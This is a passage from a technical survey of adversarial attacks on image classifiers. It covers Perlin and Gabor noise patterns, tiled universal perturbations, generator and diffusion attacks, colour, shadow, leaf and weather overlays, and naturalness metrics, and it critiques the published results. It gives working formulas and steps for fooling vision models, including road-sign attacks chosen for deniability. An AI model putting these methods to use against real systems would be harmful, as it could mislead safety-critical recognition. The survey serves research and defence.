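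The size of LTA's perturbations also undermines the comparison with rival attacks. LTA's typical change of 19.7 exceeds the nominal limit of 16, which it enforces only through a penalty. P2FA's typical change was 11.5. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack changes its pixel values by about 12.8. LTA's lead could therefore come from larger changes as well as smoother ones. Setting the nominal limit anywhere from 4 to 32 hardly affected LTA's success, which suggests the penalty did little to limit the size of the changes.

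### Patterns from a formula

If victim models are sensitive to textures as such, a texture should fool them even when nobody has trained or optimised it. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González tested this in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). They used procedural noise, which computer graphics artists use to draw clouds, marble and other natural surfaces. A formula produces the pattern from a few numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to train a network or have access to the victim's weights.

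One of their two formulas was Perlin noise:

1. Lay a square grid over the image and give each grid point a random direction, in the form of an arrow of length 1.
2. For each pixel, find the four corners of the square around it. At each corner, take the dot product of the arrow with the offset from that corner to the pixel. The result is positive if the pixel lies in the direction of the arrow and negative if it lies the opposite way.
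3. Blend the four results according to the pixel's position in the square. The weights follow the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so that neighbouring squares join without a visible seam.

For a pixel in the centre of a square with sides of length 1, its offsets from the corners are (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). If the arrows at those corners are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. All four corners count equally at the centre, so the noise value is the average of the dot products, 0.25.

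Co and colleagues added up to four layers of this noise, each with a grid twice as fine as the one before, to obtain a total S. They then turned S into bands with

G(x, y) = sin(2π · φ · S(x, y))

where φ sets how closely the bands are spaced. With φ = 4, a rise of 0.25 in S takes the sine through one full cycle, from dark to light and back. The result looks like the contour lines on a map. Four numbers control the pattern: the width and height of the grid squares, the number of layers, and φ.

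Co and colleagues drew 1,000 Perlin patterns with random settings and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale. They counted every wrong label as an evasion, including mistakes that the model made without an attack. The table gives the results for one pattern, with the clean error rate for comparison.

| Model | Wrong without an attack | Wrong with the Perlin pattern | Increase in points |
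|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | 51.5 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | 50.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | 38.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | 25.8 |

The last model had gone through ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacks computed on other models to the training images. The pattern still more than doubled its error rate.

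This pattern's 73.2% on Inception v3 equals the highest score of any Perlin pattern on that model, but typical Perlin patterns also worked, with a median of 57.7%. Random noise that changed every pixel value by exactly 16, up or down, had a median of only 27.0%, less than five points above the clean error rate. No pattern within the limit can change the pixels more than this noise does, so the difference must come from how the changes are arranged.

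Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, repeated the comparison with an even simpler pattern. A Gabor kernel is a small patch of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges, and Gabor noise scatters copies of it over the image. This time they used a limit of 12 and counted only labels that changed, so the models' original mistakes do not inflate the results. These are the medians over 1,000 patterns of each kind:

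| Model | Gabor noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, which is striped. A model's sensitivity to stripes therefore doesn't just reflect its sensitivity to noise in general.

Co and colleagues chose Gabor noise because convolutional networks trained on photographs learn filters that look like Gabor kernels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes add up in a weighted sum when their signs match those of the weights, which may explain why this resemblance matters. For example, a filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. If the weights have equal magnitude, changing each pixel value by one unit shifts the filter's output by 27 times a single weight when all the signs match, but by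 only about 5 times when they are random, because most of the changes cancel out. Stripes of the right width and direction match the filter in many places at once.

The resemblance is suggestive, but neither study measured which filters the noise disturbed. Another possible explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. In the 2018 paper, Co and colleagues say this does not fully explain the effect, because it does not show why a small and sometimes invisible change in texture should alter the label.

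The wrong labels are usually spread across many classes, which suggests that these patterns disrupt simple features that many classes share rather than imitate a particular class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most 10% of the images. There were exceptions, including a Gabor pattern that made Inception v3 label 37.8% of the images that fooled it as "window screen".

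The results also do not show that low frequencies are generally more effective. Gabor patterns with wider bands fooled the models more often, but for Perlin noise, narrower bands tended to work better on the four models without adversarial training.

### Repeating a small patch

Random noise and Perlin noise differ in many ways, including smoothness and scale. Huang and colleagues looked at repetition more directly, first by editing their coral pattern by hand. The original pattern changed 80.3% of ResNet-50's labels. When they copied its top left quarter and pasted it over the less coral-like centre, the rate rose to 81.1%. With four copies of a smaller piece, one-sixteenth of the pattern, it rose to 84.3%. They did no optimisation after the edit, so the extra copies must have caused the improvement.

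Their method, TSC-UAP, builds the repetition into the search. The attacker optimises a small patch v and tiles it to fill the image. A split ratio α sets the number of copies along each side:

maximise the average loss on x + T(v, α) over v, with no pixel change above ε

where T is the tiling operation. For an image 224 pixels on a side, α = 8 means a patch of 28 by 28 pixels that appears 64 times, and α = 1 means no repetition. Each step computes the gradient for the whole tiled pattern and uses it to update the single patch. Huang and colleagues set ε to 10 on the 0–255 scale and obtained these fooling rates:

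| Split ratio | Side of patch in pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 80.30% | 82.44% | 66.05% | 94.08% |
| 2 | 112 | 87.22% | 90.37% | 78.83% | 97.01% |
| 4 | 56 | 89.92% | 92.88% | 82.26% | 97.25% |
| 8 | 28 | 92.73% | 86.57% | 85.18% | 99.19% |
| 16 | 14 | 78.47% | 83.54% | 79.26% | 97.53% |
| 32 | 7 | 53.96% | 79.39% | 51.24% | 74.65% |

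Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 11.77 points with the best ratio for each model. An attacker who always used a ratio of 8 would gain 10.2 points on the model under attack and 15.2 points in transfer to the other three, though patterns computed on MobileNet-v2 gained little in transfer at that ratio.

The ordinary search can also produce any tiled pattern, so a perfect search without tiling would do at least as well on its training images as one with tiling. Huang and colleagues think tiling helps because convolutional networks classify by local texture, and a smaller patch concentrates the search on it. But tiling also reduces the number of values to learn, from 150,528 to 2,352 at a ratio of 8. With only 1,000 training images, a search with fewer values may overfit less. Under both explanations, tiling should improve results on new images and other models, and the experiment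 does not distinguish between them. At a ratio of 32, only 147 values remain, which Huang and colleagues consider too few for a strong attack.

Their targeted attacks help separate two effects of a texture, changing the label at all and changing it to the target class. For five target classes, including starfish and pineapple, they recorded how often the pattern had each effect on ResNet-50. The table shows the averages across the five classes.

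| Split ratio | Label changed | Label changed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 27.0% |
| 8 | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 0.1% |

With patches of 14 pixels, the pattern changed half of all labels but almost never produced the target. A patch of that size is probably too small to hold the features of a starfish, but repeating it still disrupts recognition. The Perlin patterns also caused many wrong labels, with no dominant class. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed with a texture that resembles nothing in particular, although a targeted attack seems to need one that resembles the target class.

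### What happens inside the generator?

A universal pattern is the same for every photograph, but an image-dependent generator could place its changes on the object. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how much information about the object existing generators retain while they build a perturbation. These generators have six residual blocks between the layers that shrink the image and those that enlarge it. Jeong and colleagues grouped the blocks into early, middle and late pairs. By their description, the early pair still shows the object's outline, the middle pair distorts it, and the late pair mainly adds fine, noise-like detail.

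They measured the change in four steps:

1. Take the feature maps that a block outputs for a photograph.
2. Sort the positions in these maps into two clusters with similar feature values, one for the foreground and one for the background.
3. Compute the IoU between the foreground cluster and the object's true outline, from a version of ImageNet that includes such outlines.
4. Compute the standard deviation of this overlap across the blocks, which Jeong and colleagues call variability.

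For BIA, the overlap with the object was low even in the generator's early blocks, at 36.17%, and fell to 33.79% in the middle blocks and 30.20% in the late ones.

In the figures that Jeong and colleagues report, attacks with lower variability tended to transfer better. Ranking the attacks by variability gives almost the same order as ranking them by how accurate classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft remained under attack. But this is a correlation among only six methods, which also differ in their losses. CDA and BIA had nearly equal variability, at 2.77 and 2.82, but the classifiers were 69.9% accurate under CDA and 51.1% under BIA.

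To reduce the drift, Jeong and colleagues trained two copies of the generator. The "student" learns in the usual way. The "teacher" follows slowly, with its weights θ′ updated after each step from the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

After 1,000 steps, the teacher's starting weights still make up about 37% of its current ones. This averaging smooths out short-lived changes in the student. An extra term in the loss then compares the two copies' features in the first two blocks:

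max(0, τ − cosine similarity)

If the threshold τ were 0.9 and the similarity 0.8, the penalty would be 0.1. There is no penalty when the similarity is above the threshold. The method, SCGA, adds a weighted sum of the blocks' penalties to the attack's existing loss. It affects only training, so producing an attack takes no longer than before. After training, the attacker keeps the teacher.

Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to all six attacks. Three of them are newer than those described so far. GAMA and PDCL guide training with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, while FACL works on the frequencies in the surrogate's features. The last column of the table shows the average change in attack success on other ImageNet classifiers, counting only images they had labelled correctly.

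| Attack | Overlap, early → middle → late | Variability, before → after | Change in attack success, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 37.72 → 36.74 → 32.14 | 2.77 → 1.51 | +8.55 |
| LTP | 32.48 → 28.16 → 28.16 | 2.59 → 2.98 | +8.47 |
| BIA | 36.17 → 33.79 → 30.20 | 2.82 → 2.06 | +1.47 |
| GAMA | 36.55 → 35.95 → 31.57 | 2.46 → 1.41 | +1.44 |
| FACL | 36.48 → 34.38 → 31.76 | 2.19 → 1.17 | +1.35 |
| PDCL | 35.31 → 33.59 → 31.00 | 2.08 → 0.71 | +0.09 |

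All six attacks improved, but the gains did not match the changes in variability. For LTP, variability rose from 2.59 to 2.98, yet success increased by 8.47 points. For PDCL, variability fell the most and success barely changed. Jeong and colleagues suggest that PDCL's use of CLIP already provides much of the same benefit, which could explain PDCL's small gain but not LTP's large one. If steadier overlap with the object were the main reason for the improvement, LTP should have become worse.

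The frequencies of the features inside the generators are no better as an explanation. In the late blocks, SCGA raised the share of energy in low frequencies from 0.77 to 0.96 for CDA and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.75 for LTP, yet both attacks gained about 8.5 points. Jeong and colleagues say that LTP had relied too much on low frequencies and that SCGA restored some detail. This may be so, but the explanation is hard to test if it fits a change in either direction.

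The evidence that the early blocks matter is better. With BIA as the base, Jeong and colleagues applied the comparison between student and teacher to different blocks and tested the resulting attacks on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Accuracy under attack was 51.1% without the teacher or the comparison. Applying the comparison to the early blocks lowered it to 47.1%, the late blocks to 49.0% and the middle blocks to 51.0%, while applying it to all of them left accuracy at 51.1%. Keeping the early features steady therefore improved the attack, but it is not clear that preserving the object's outline was the reason.

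## What changes when the pattern is allowed to be visible?

An attacker who drops the per-pixel limit can recolour an image, add rain to it or redraw it entirely, provided the result still looks like an ordinary picture. In *ColorFool*, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) argued for dropping the limit because bounded perturbations rarely fooled models other than the surrogate and simple filters can remove their fine noise. They created attacks using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested them on two other classifiers. The table shows how often the label changed on ImageNet photographs.

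| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Every pixel, slightly | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| SparseFool | A few pixels | 98.7% | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| SemanticAdv | All colours | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | Colours, region by region | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

The two colour attacks transferred far better than I-FGSM and SparseFool, but those are weak baselines. Trained generators such as LTP later fooled most other convolutional classifiers while keeping their changes to the image within a small limit. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage for ColorFool. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, four other classifiers averaged 69.9% accuracy on clean images, 55.7% under FGSM and 56.3% under ColorFool. Visible changes therefore do not always transfer better than bounded ones.

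Attackers also have practical reasons to use visible changes. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) points out that a camera can hardly capture fine noise on a distant object. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) chose leaves to give the attack plausible deniability, since a leaf on a road sign could have come from a nearby tree.

### What replaces the limit?

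Researchers differ on what "natural" should mean. Fazlija and colleagues call altered images natural if people rate them about as real as the originals. Gao and colleagues accept a pattern that people notice, as long as it looks like something a camera might have recorded. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues allow an attack to add glasses to a face, which anyone comparing the two pictures would see.

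Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, go furthest and keep only the subject of the picture. They start from the kind of sum that C&W minimises, D + c·f, where D is the distance from the original image and f is small when the model gives the target label. They turn this sum into a probability for each candidate image x′:

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c·f(x′)) · exp(−D(x, x′))

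A candidate with D = 1 and c·f = 5 has a weight of e⁻⁶, while one with D = 4 and c·f = 1 has a weight of e⁻⁵. The second candidate is about 2.7 times as likely, although it is further from the original. If D is the squared L2 distance, the factor e⁻ᴰ is a bell curve centred on the original image. Zhang and colleagues replace that curve with a generative model trained on many pictures of the same subject.

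In one example, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on a few photographs of a particular corgi, then used it to make pictures of the dog in other poses and places. A new picture of the same dog on a beach counts as close to the original, so the attack has many more candidates to choose from. The method would suit an attacker who can choose which picture to upload, but not one who must alter a given photograph.

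### Changing the colours

SemanticAdv, the simplest of the colour attacks, draws one random shift in hue and one in saturation, applies both to the whole image, and tries again until the label changes or it has made 1,000 attempts. Brightness stays the same, so objects keep their shapes, but skin may turn green.

ColorFool avoids the most obvious of these errors with hand-written rules:

1. A segmentation network divides the image into regions and identifies people, sky, water and vegetation.
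2. The attacker converts the image to the Lab colour system. L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. L stays fixed.
3. People keep their colours. Sky and water can shift only within the green and blue half of each scale, and vegetation only within green and yellow. Everything else can take any colour.
4. On attempt n of a maximum N, the attacker multiplies the random shifts by n/N, so early attempts make small changes. The search stops when the label changes.

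For example, if the b values in a patch of sky run from −40 to −10, the rules allow a shift between −88 and +10. The largest upward shift brings the highest value to 0, so no part of the sky turns yellow.

The attacker needs only the label that the victim model predicts, not the model's gradients, and can use an image of any size. Gao and colleagues class ColorFool as a local attack, but it can recolour everything except people.

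Other colour attacks do not rely on random shifts. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes Adversarial Colour Enhancement, which passes every pixel through an adjustable curve made of straight segments, like the curves tool in photo-editing software. Another attack, cAdv, uses a learned generator, a colourisation network tuned to make the classifier fail. The attack removes the colour from a photograph and has this network restore it.

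### Shadows, weather and dirty lenses

The attack in *Shadows can be Dangerous* darkens a selected region shaped like a natural shadow. An attacker can cast the shadow without touching the object. According to *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024), the attack works in a black-box setting, on digital images and in physical tests.

Etim's leaf attack also changes only one region. For each of three kinds of leaf, a grid search tried different positions, eight rotations and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area, and kept the placement that gave the most confident wrong label. The leaves were digital overlays on photographs of five signs. Ten of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign fooled the classifier. All three leaves worked on the "merge" sign, but none worked on "yield". A leaf that covers half a sign hides much of what identifies it, so ordinary obstruction may have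 caused some of these errors.

Haze and vignetting affect the whole image, and Gao and colleagues class both as attacks built on fixed formulas. In the standard model of haze, each pixel becomes

t · scene + (1 − t) · A

where A is the brightness of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through it. With t = 0.7 and A = 220, a pixel of 100 becomes 136. An attacker can search for values of A and t that mislead the model. Vignetting darkens an image towards its corners, as some lenses do, and the attacker can adjust how quickly the brightness falls. A formula of this kind produces only one type of pattern.

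Gao and colleagues instead trained separate generators for rain streaks, raindrops, snowflakes and lens dirt, each on 2,000 example patterns. They made all the raindrop examples from a single image found online, using a program that synthesises similar textures. For lens dirt, they scattered 30 to 60 white dots on a dark background and blurred them.

The attack itself is a latent search of 300 steps. For three of the patterns, the attacker combines the output P with the photograph I by simple addition:

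I′ = I + γ · P

The factor γ is 0.3 for raindrops and snowflakes, and −0.3 for lens dirt, which darkens the image. A pattern value of 200 for a raindrop or snowflake therefore raises a pixel by 60, almost four times the common L∞ limit of 16. Rain streaks need a more complicated formula that accounts for the distance to each part of the scene.

### Changing attributes or redrawing the image

Joshi and colleagues used a Fader Network, a generator that compresses a face and rebuilds it according to separate settings for attributes such as glasses or age. The attack targets a classifier that labels faces male or female, using the classifier's gradients to adjust these settings until its label changes. Attacks that could change more attributes were more effective. However, the attacker needs a generator trained on the right attributes, and a generator trained on faces can't be used for street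 scenes.

Some attacks, such as the StyleGAN2 attack described earlier, search through the latent code of a general image generator. This code has no named settings, and the search may change any part of the picture.

| Type of attack | What produces the change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | Random shifts within hand-written ranges | Everything except people |
| Shadow | A darkening formula | One region |
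| Leaf | A picture of a leaf, placed by search | Part of the sign |
| Haze, vignetting | A physical formula | Whole image |
| Raindrops, rain, snow, lens dirt | A learned generator, then a formula to add the pattern | Whole image |
| Face attributes | A learned generator | Mainly the chosen attribute |
| Latent code of an image generator | A learned generator | Whole image |

### Diffusion attacks and IDATA

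Recent whole-image attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Stable Diffusion applies these steps to the latent code, between the encoder and the decoder. A typical attack runs the steps in reverse to add noise to a photograph's latent code, changes the noisy code, and then removes the noise. It uses the surrogate's loss on the finished image to improve the change.

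To compute that gradient, the attacker normally has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, designed an attack that avoids this storage:

1. Encode the photograph and keep two copies of its latent code.
2. Run both copies 20 steps towards noise, out of a possible 50.
3. Split the noisy codes into low and high frequencies, and add an adjustable change δ to the low frequencies only.
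4. Remove the noise through the same 20 steps, with the name of the true class as a text prompt, and decode both copies.
5. Adjust δ to raise the surrogate's loss on both images, with a penalty for looking different from the original.

Steps 3 to 5 run 20 times, and the first copy becomes the attack image.

The second copy makes each step reversible. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two codes, ε the network that predicts the noise, and a and b fixed numbers for the step. The main part of a denoising step is

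u₁ = a·z₁ + b·ε(z₂)

u₂ = a·z₂ + b·ε(u₁)

For example, let a and b both be 1 and let ε square its input. Codes of 3 and 2 then become u₁ = 3 + 2² = 7 and u₂ = 2 + 7² = 51. Subtracting 7² from 51 recovers the 2, and subtracting 2² from 7 then recovers the 3. The steps can be reversed even though squaring itself cannot, since 3 and −3 have the same square. The attacker can therefore recompute each earlier code when the gradient is calculated. Another reversible step mixes the two copies slightly.

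The split in step 3 uses a Haar wavelet, which separates the average of neighbouring values from their differences. For example, the pair 10 and 14 has an average of 12 and a difference of 4. Raising only the average by 3 gives 13 and 17, which still differ by 4.

Pan and colleagues tested IDATA on 1,000 images and 11 classifiers. The table shows the average attack success on the ten models other than the surrogate. The first column of results gives the better of two bounded attacks, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, and the next three cover earlier diffusion attacks. The published averages for Inception v3 include the surrogate, so the figures here are recalculated without it.

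| Surrogate | Best bounded attack | ACA | DiffAttack | DiffAdvMAP | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.7% | 60.5% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | 32.6% | 36.7% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 55.1% | 64.2% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B, neither convolutional nor a transformer | 30.9% | 55.2% | 53.1% | 50.7% | 56.6% |

The models got 10.6% of the images wrong without an attack, and the success rates seem to include these mistakes. IDATA beats the bounded attacks by 5 to 26 points but leads the best earlier diffusion attack by at most 2.

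Even the ranking of the diffusion attacks is uncertain. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 62.3% for ACA on nine of the same models, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, far above the 36.7% in Pan and colleagues' test. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference for ACA, because the two papers' averages for DiffAttack are nearly identical, at 34.5% and 34.6%. Wang and colleagues' own attack, HAM, changes the latent code at every denoising step instead of just one. It averaged 66.6% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but Pan and colleagues did not test it.

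IDATA's clearest advantage is its lower memory use. Pan and colleagues switched its two main parts on and off:

| Version | Average attack success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Low-frequency limit only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Reversible steps only | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features that a recognition network computes from them. A lower score means the images look more alike. The reversible steps cut memory by about two-thirds without weakening the attack, so it can run on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. They also require extra computation, because each step predicts the noise twice and the gradient calculation recomputes earlier codes. Wang and colleagues timed the other diffusion attacks at 21.6 seconds per image for HAM, 29.9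 for DiffAttack and more than 200 for ACA.

The low-frequency limit improves similarity to the original image, but it lowered success by more than two points in Pan and colleagues' test, with or without the reversible steps. They nevertheless say that it improves transfer.

### Does the result look natural?

Most papers answer this question with automatic scores. Gao and colleagues used three that need no original image for comparison, and a lower value is better on each:

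- BRISQUE predicts a quality rating from local brightness patterns, after training on images that people have rated.
- NIQE measures how far an image's statistics are from those of undistorted photographs.
- PIQE estimates the distortion in small blocks of the image and combines the results.

They scored attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Images | BRISQUE | NIQE | PIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.4 | 3.7 | 32.1 |
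| C&W | 32.2 | 8.5 | 36.2 |
| FGSM | 43.9 | 17.9 | 59.2 |
| Haze | 41.7 | 12.8 | 72.2 |
| Vignetting | 33.2 | 9.3 | 32.9 |
| ColorFool | 29.5 | 5.2 | 31.3 |
| Shadow | 30.7 | 5.2 | 31.0 |
| Rain streaks | 30.4 | 5.7 | 30.5 |
| Lens dirt | 27.4 | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| Snowflakes | 32.6 | 4.9 | 33.2 |
| Raindrops | 31.2 | 6.5 | 32.9 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that their attacks have the best image quality, but a different one of their patterns leads on each score: lens dirt on BRISQUE, snowflakes on NIQE and rain streaks on PIQE. Raindrops do worse than both ColorFool and Shadow on all three.

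The scores are also a poor guide to whether a person would notice the change. Four of the attacks, including rain streaks, get better PIQE scores than the clean photographs. C&W, which searches for the smallest change that works, scores worse on NIQE than any of the four visible patterns that Gao and colleagues generated. These measures seem to penalise faint noise more than a smooth, obvious overlay.

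Shamsabadi and colleagues' results show the same problem with NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. Without its rules for people, sky, water and vegetation, ColorFool produced colours that they call unrealistic. Yet in attacks against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, images made with and without the rules both scored 5.24 on NIMA, and clean images scored 5.23.

LPIPS compares the result with the original, so it at least measures change. But IDATA uses LPIPS as its penalty in step 5, so a good LPIPS score is less informative for IDATA. The values also vary between papers. For DiffAttack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues report 0.137, while Wang and colleagues report 0.237.

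Fazlija and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether images looked real or modified. The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study covered three colour attacks (SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP).

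An attack passed only if the data showed that its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real images. Finding no difference was not enough, because a small study could miss one that existed. In the SemanticAdv experiment, real images averaged only 0.92, which means participants often doubted them too. The attacked images therefore needed an average of at least 0.72. All six attacks failed the test.

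The participants had just practised spotting alterations and knew that some images had been altered, so a casual viewer might miss more. The attacked model was a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary model.

The study did not include IDATA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA's LPIPS is 0.133, almost the same as DiffAttack's 0.137 in the same comparison. Since DiffAttack failed with human raters, IDATA's score is weak evidence that it would pass.

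The raindrop attack was not in the study either, and it is harder to guess how participants would have rated it. Participants judged whether an image had been modified, not whether they could see anything unusual in it. Real photographs sometimes have raindrops on the lens, so people could see the pattern clearly and still rate the image as real. Gao and colleagues say their patterns are hard to recognise as attacks without the original image, but their evidence is example pictures and automatic scores, not human ratings.

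## Why were earlier generators tied to one image size?

Rain or dirt on a lens can cover a whole photograph, so a generator that imitates it must produce a pattern as large as the photograph. Gao and colleagues argue that earlier generators of whole-image attacks could not do this for images of any size. They list eight works, including GAP, and write that the attacker must retrain the whole network when the image size changes. This is true of some generators but not of GAP. An attack can depend on image size for four reasons, and only one requires retraining.

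### A fully connected first layer fixes the output size

A generator that starts from a latent code has to turn a list of numbers into a grid, and many GANs do this with a fully connected layer. For example, suppose that the code has 128 numbers and the first layer outputs a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 512 values at each. That makes 8,192 outputs, each with a weight for every number in the code, or about 1.05 million weights. Five more layers then double the height and width:

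4 → 8 → 16 → 32 → 64 → 128

The output is always 128 by 128 pixels, whatever the code contains. An attacker who wanted 256 by 256 would have to train the network again, either with a starting grid of 8 by 8 or with a sixth doubling layer. The larger grid would require 4.2 million weights in the first layer, four times as many as the trained network has there, and a sixth doubling layer would also need new weights.

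Some GANs can output an image from several of their layers, which in this example might give sizes of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. Gao and colleagues point out that this still allows only a few preset sizes. None of these would fit a Cityscapes street scene, which is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels.

Each of the attack's own networks is also tied to one output size. One design outputs patches of 64 by 64 pixels for rain streaks and snowflakes, and another outputs patches of 32 by 32 pixels for raindrops and lens dirt. The attack covers images of other sizes by joining patches together.

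### A stored pattern has a fixed number of pixels

Once computed, a universal perturbation is a fixed array with one number for each colour of each pixel. A Cityscapes photograph has about 6.3 million such values, 42 times as many as an image 224 pixels on a side, so the attacker must stretch or repeat a pattern computed for the smaller size.

Stretching the pattern from 224 to 2,048 pixels wide multiplies every horizontal distance by 9.14, so vertical stripes 8 pixels apart become about 73 pixels apart. The height grows only 4.57 times, so horizontal stripes with the same original spacing become about 37 pixels apart.

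This changes what the victim's filters detect. Suppose that the stripes vary smoothly between −10 and 10. The filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the value to the left of a pixel from the value to its right, so its strongest response to stripes with a period of P pixels is

20 · sin(2π / P)

This is 14.1 for a period of 8 but only 1.7 for a period of 73. The stripes still have the same contrast, but neighbouring pixels differ so little that the filter hardly responds. Filters in deeper layers cover larger areas and may respond to the wide stripes, but the attacker did not optimise the pattern for those filters. Huang and colleagues optimised a new tiled pattern for each texture scale instead of stretching one, and their patterns also worked much better at some scales than at others.

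Repeating the pattern keeps the stripes at their original width. Ten copies across and five down cover a Cityscapes photograph, with the excess trimmed. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels would line up exactly where the copies meet, because 224 is a multiple of 8, but most patterns would have visible seams. The bird-like shape in the corner of GAP's pattern for VGG-16 would also appear dozens of times.

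### Training at one size affects what the generator learns

A generator that takes a photograph as its input has neither problem, but it may still work best at the size it was trained on. GAP's ResNet generator comes from *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei, 2016), which used it to repaint photographs in the style of an artist. The generator halves the image's height and width twice before the residual blocks and doubles them twice afterward.

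The halvings determine how much of the photograph can influence each output pixel. At full size, a layer of 3 by 3 filters widens that area by 2 pixels. After two halvings, one step on the grid corresponds to four original pixels, so each layer adds 8. GAP's attacks on individual photographs use six residual blocks of two layers each, which together add 96 pixels.

In a photograph 224 pixels wide, 96 pixels span 43% of the width and might cover most of a cat's head. If the same photograph is 2,048 pixels wide, 96 pixels span less than 5% of the width and may cover only fur. The generator then has to produce a perturbation for close-up detail that was rare in its training images. This problem depends on the size of the objects in pixels, not the size of the image. A large street scene may contain a distant car about 100 pixels wide, which is similar in size to many objects in small training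 images.

Borders also affect a larger share of a small image than of a large one. Near an edge, some filters extend beyond the image, and the network has to fill in the missing values. If this affects everything within 48 pixels of an edge, half of the 96 calculated above, it affects 67% of a 224-pixel square but only 14% of a Cityscapes photograph. A generator trained on small images therefore learns mainly from areas near a border, while most of a large image is far from one.

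Neither effect stops the generator from running, and the loss of quality may be small. Johnson and colleagues trained their networks on 256 by 256 pixel images and found that they generalised to larger ones, as measured by the training objective on 50 images. However, that objective measured content and artistic style, so a network could keep producing the right style at a larger size and still become worse at fooling a classifier.

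### Victims resize and crop their input

Even a pattern that fits the photograph exactly may not reach the victim model intact, because a photograph larger than the model's input size has to be shrunk first. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers with three input sizes: 224 pixels for ResNet-50, VGG-19 and DenseNet, 299 for Inception v3 and 384 for EfficientNet.

Shrinking a photograph from 2,048 to 224 pixels wide averages about nine neighbouring pixels into one. Suppose the attacker has added stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, with values between −10 and 10 that add up to zero over any eight neighbours. The average over nine is then at most 10/9, or about 1.1, in either direction, so shrinking the image leaves little of the stripes.

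A classifier that shrinks the whole photograph would also shrink the attacker's stretched stripes from a period of 73 back to 8. Stretching a stored pattern can therefore work against such a classifier, but it may fail against a detector that processes the photograph at full size.

Yu and colleagues used shrinking itself as an attack. They used a diffusion model to create pictures whose coarse structure and fine detail belong to different objects. In one example, people see a guitar at full size, but shrinking the picture removes the fine detail and leaves what looks like a dog, and the classifier also labels it a dog.

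Cropping can remove part of a pattern. A common procedure shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224-by-224 square. A Cityscapes photograph would shrink to 512 by 256 pixels, then lose 144 pixels from both the left and the right. About 38% of the area would remain, and a shape in the corner would disappear.

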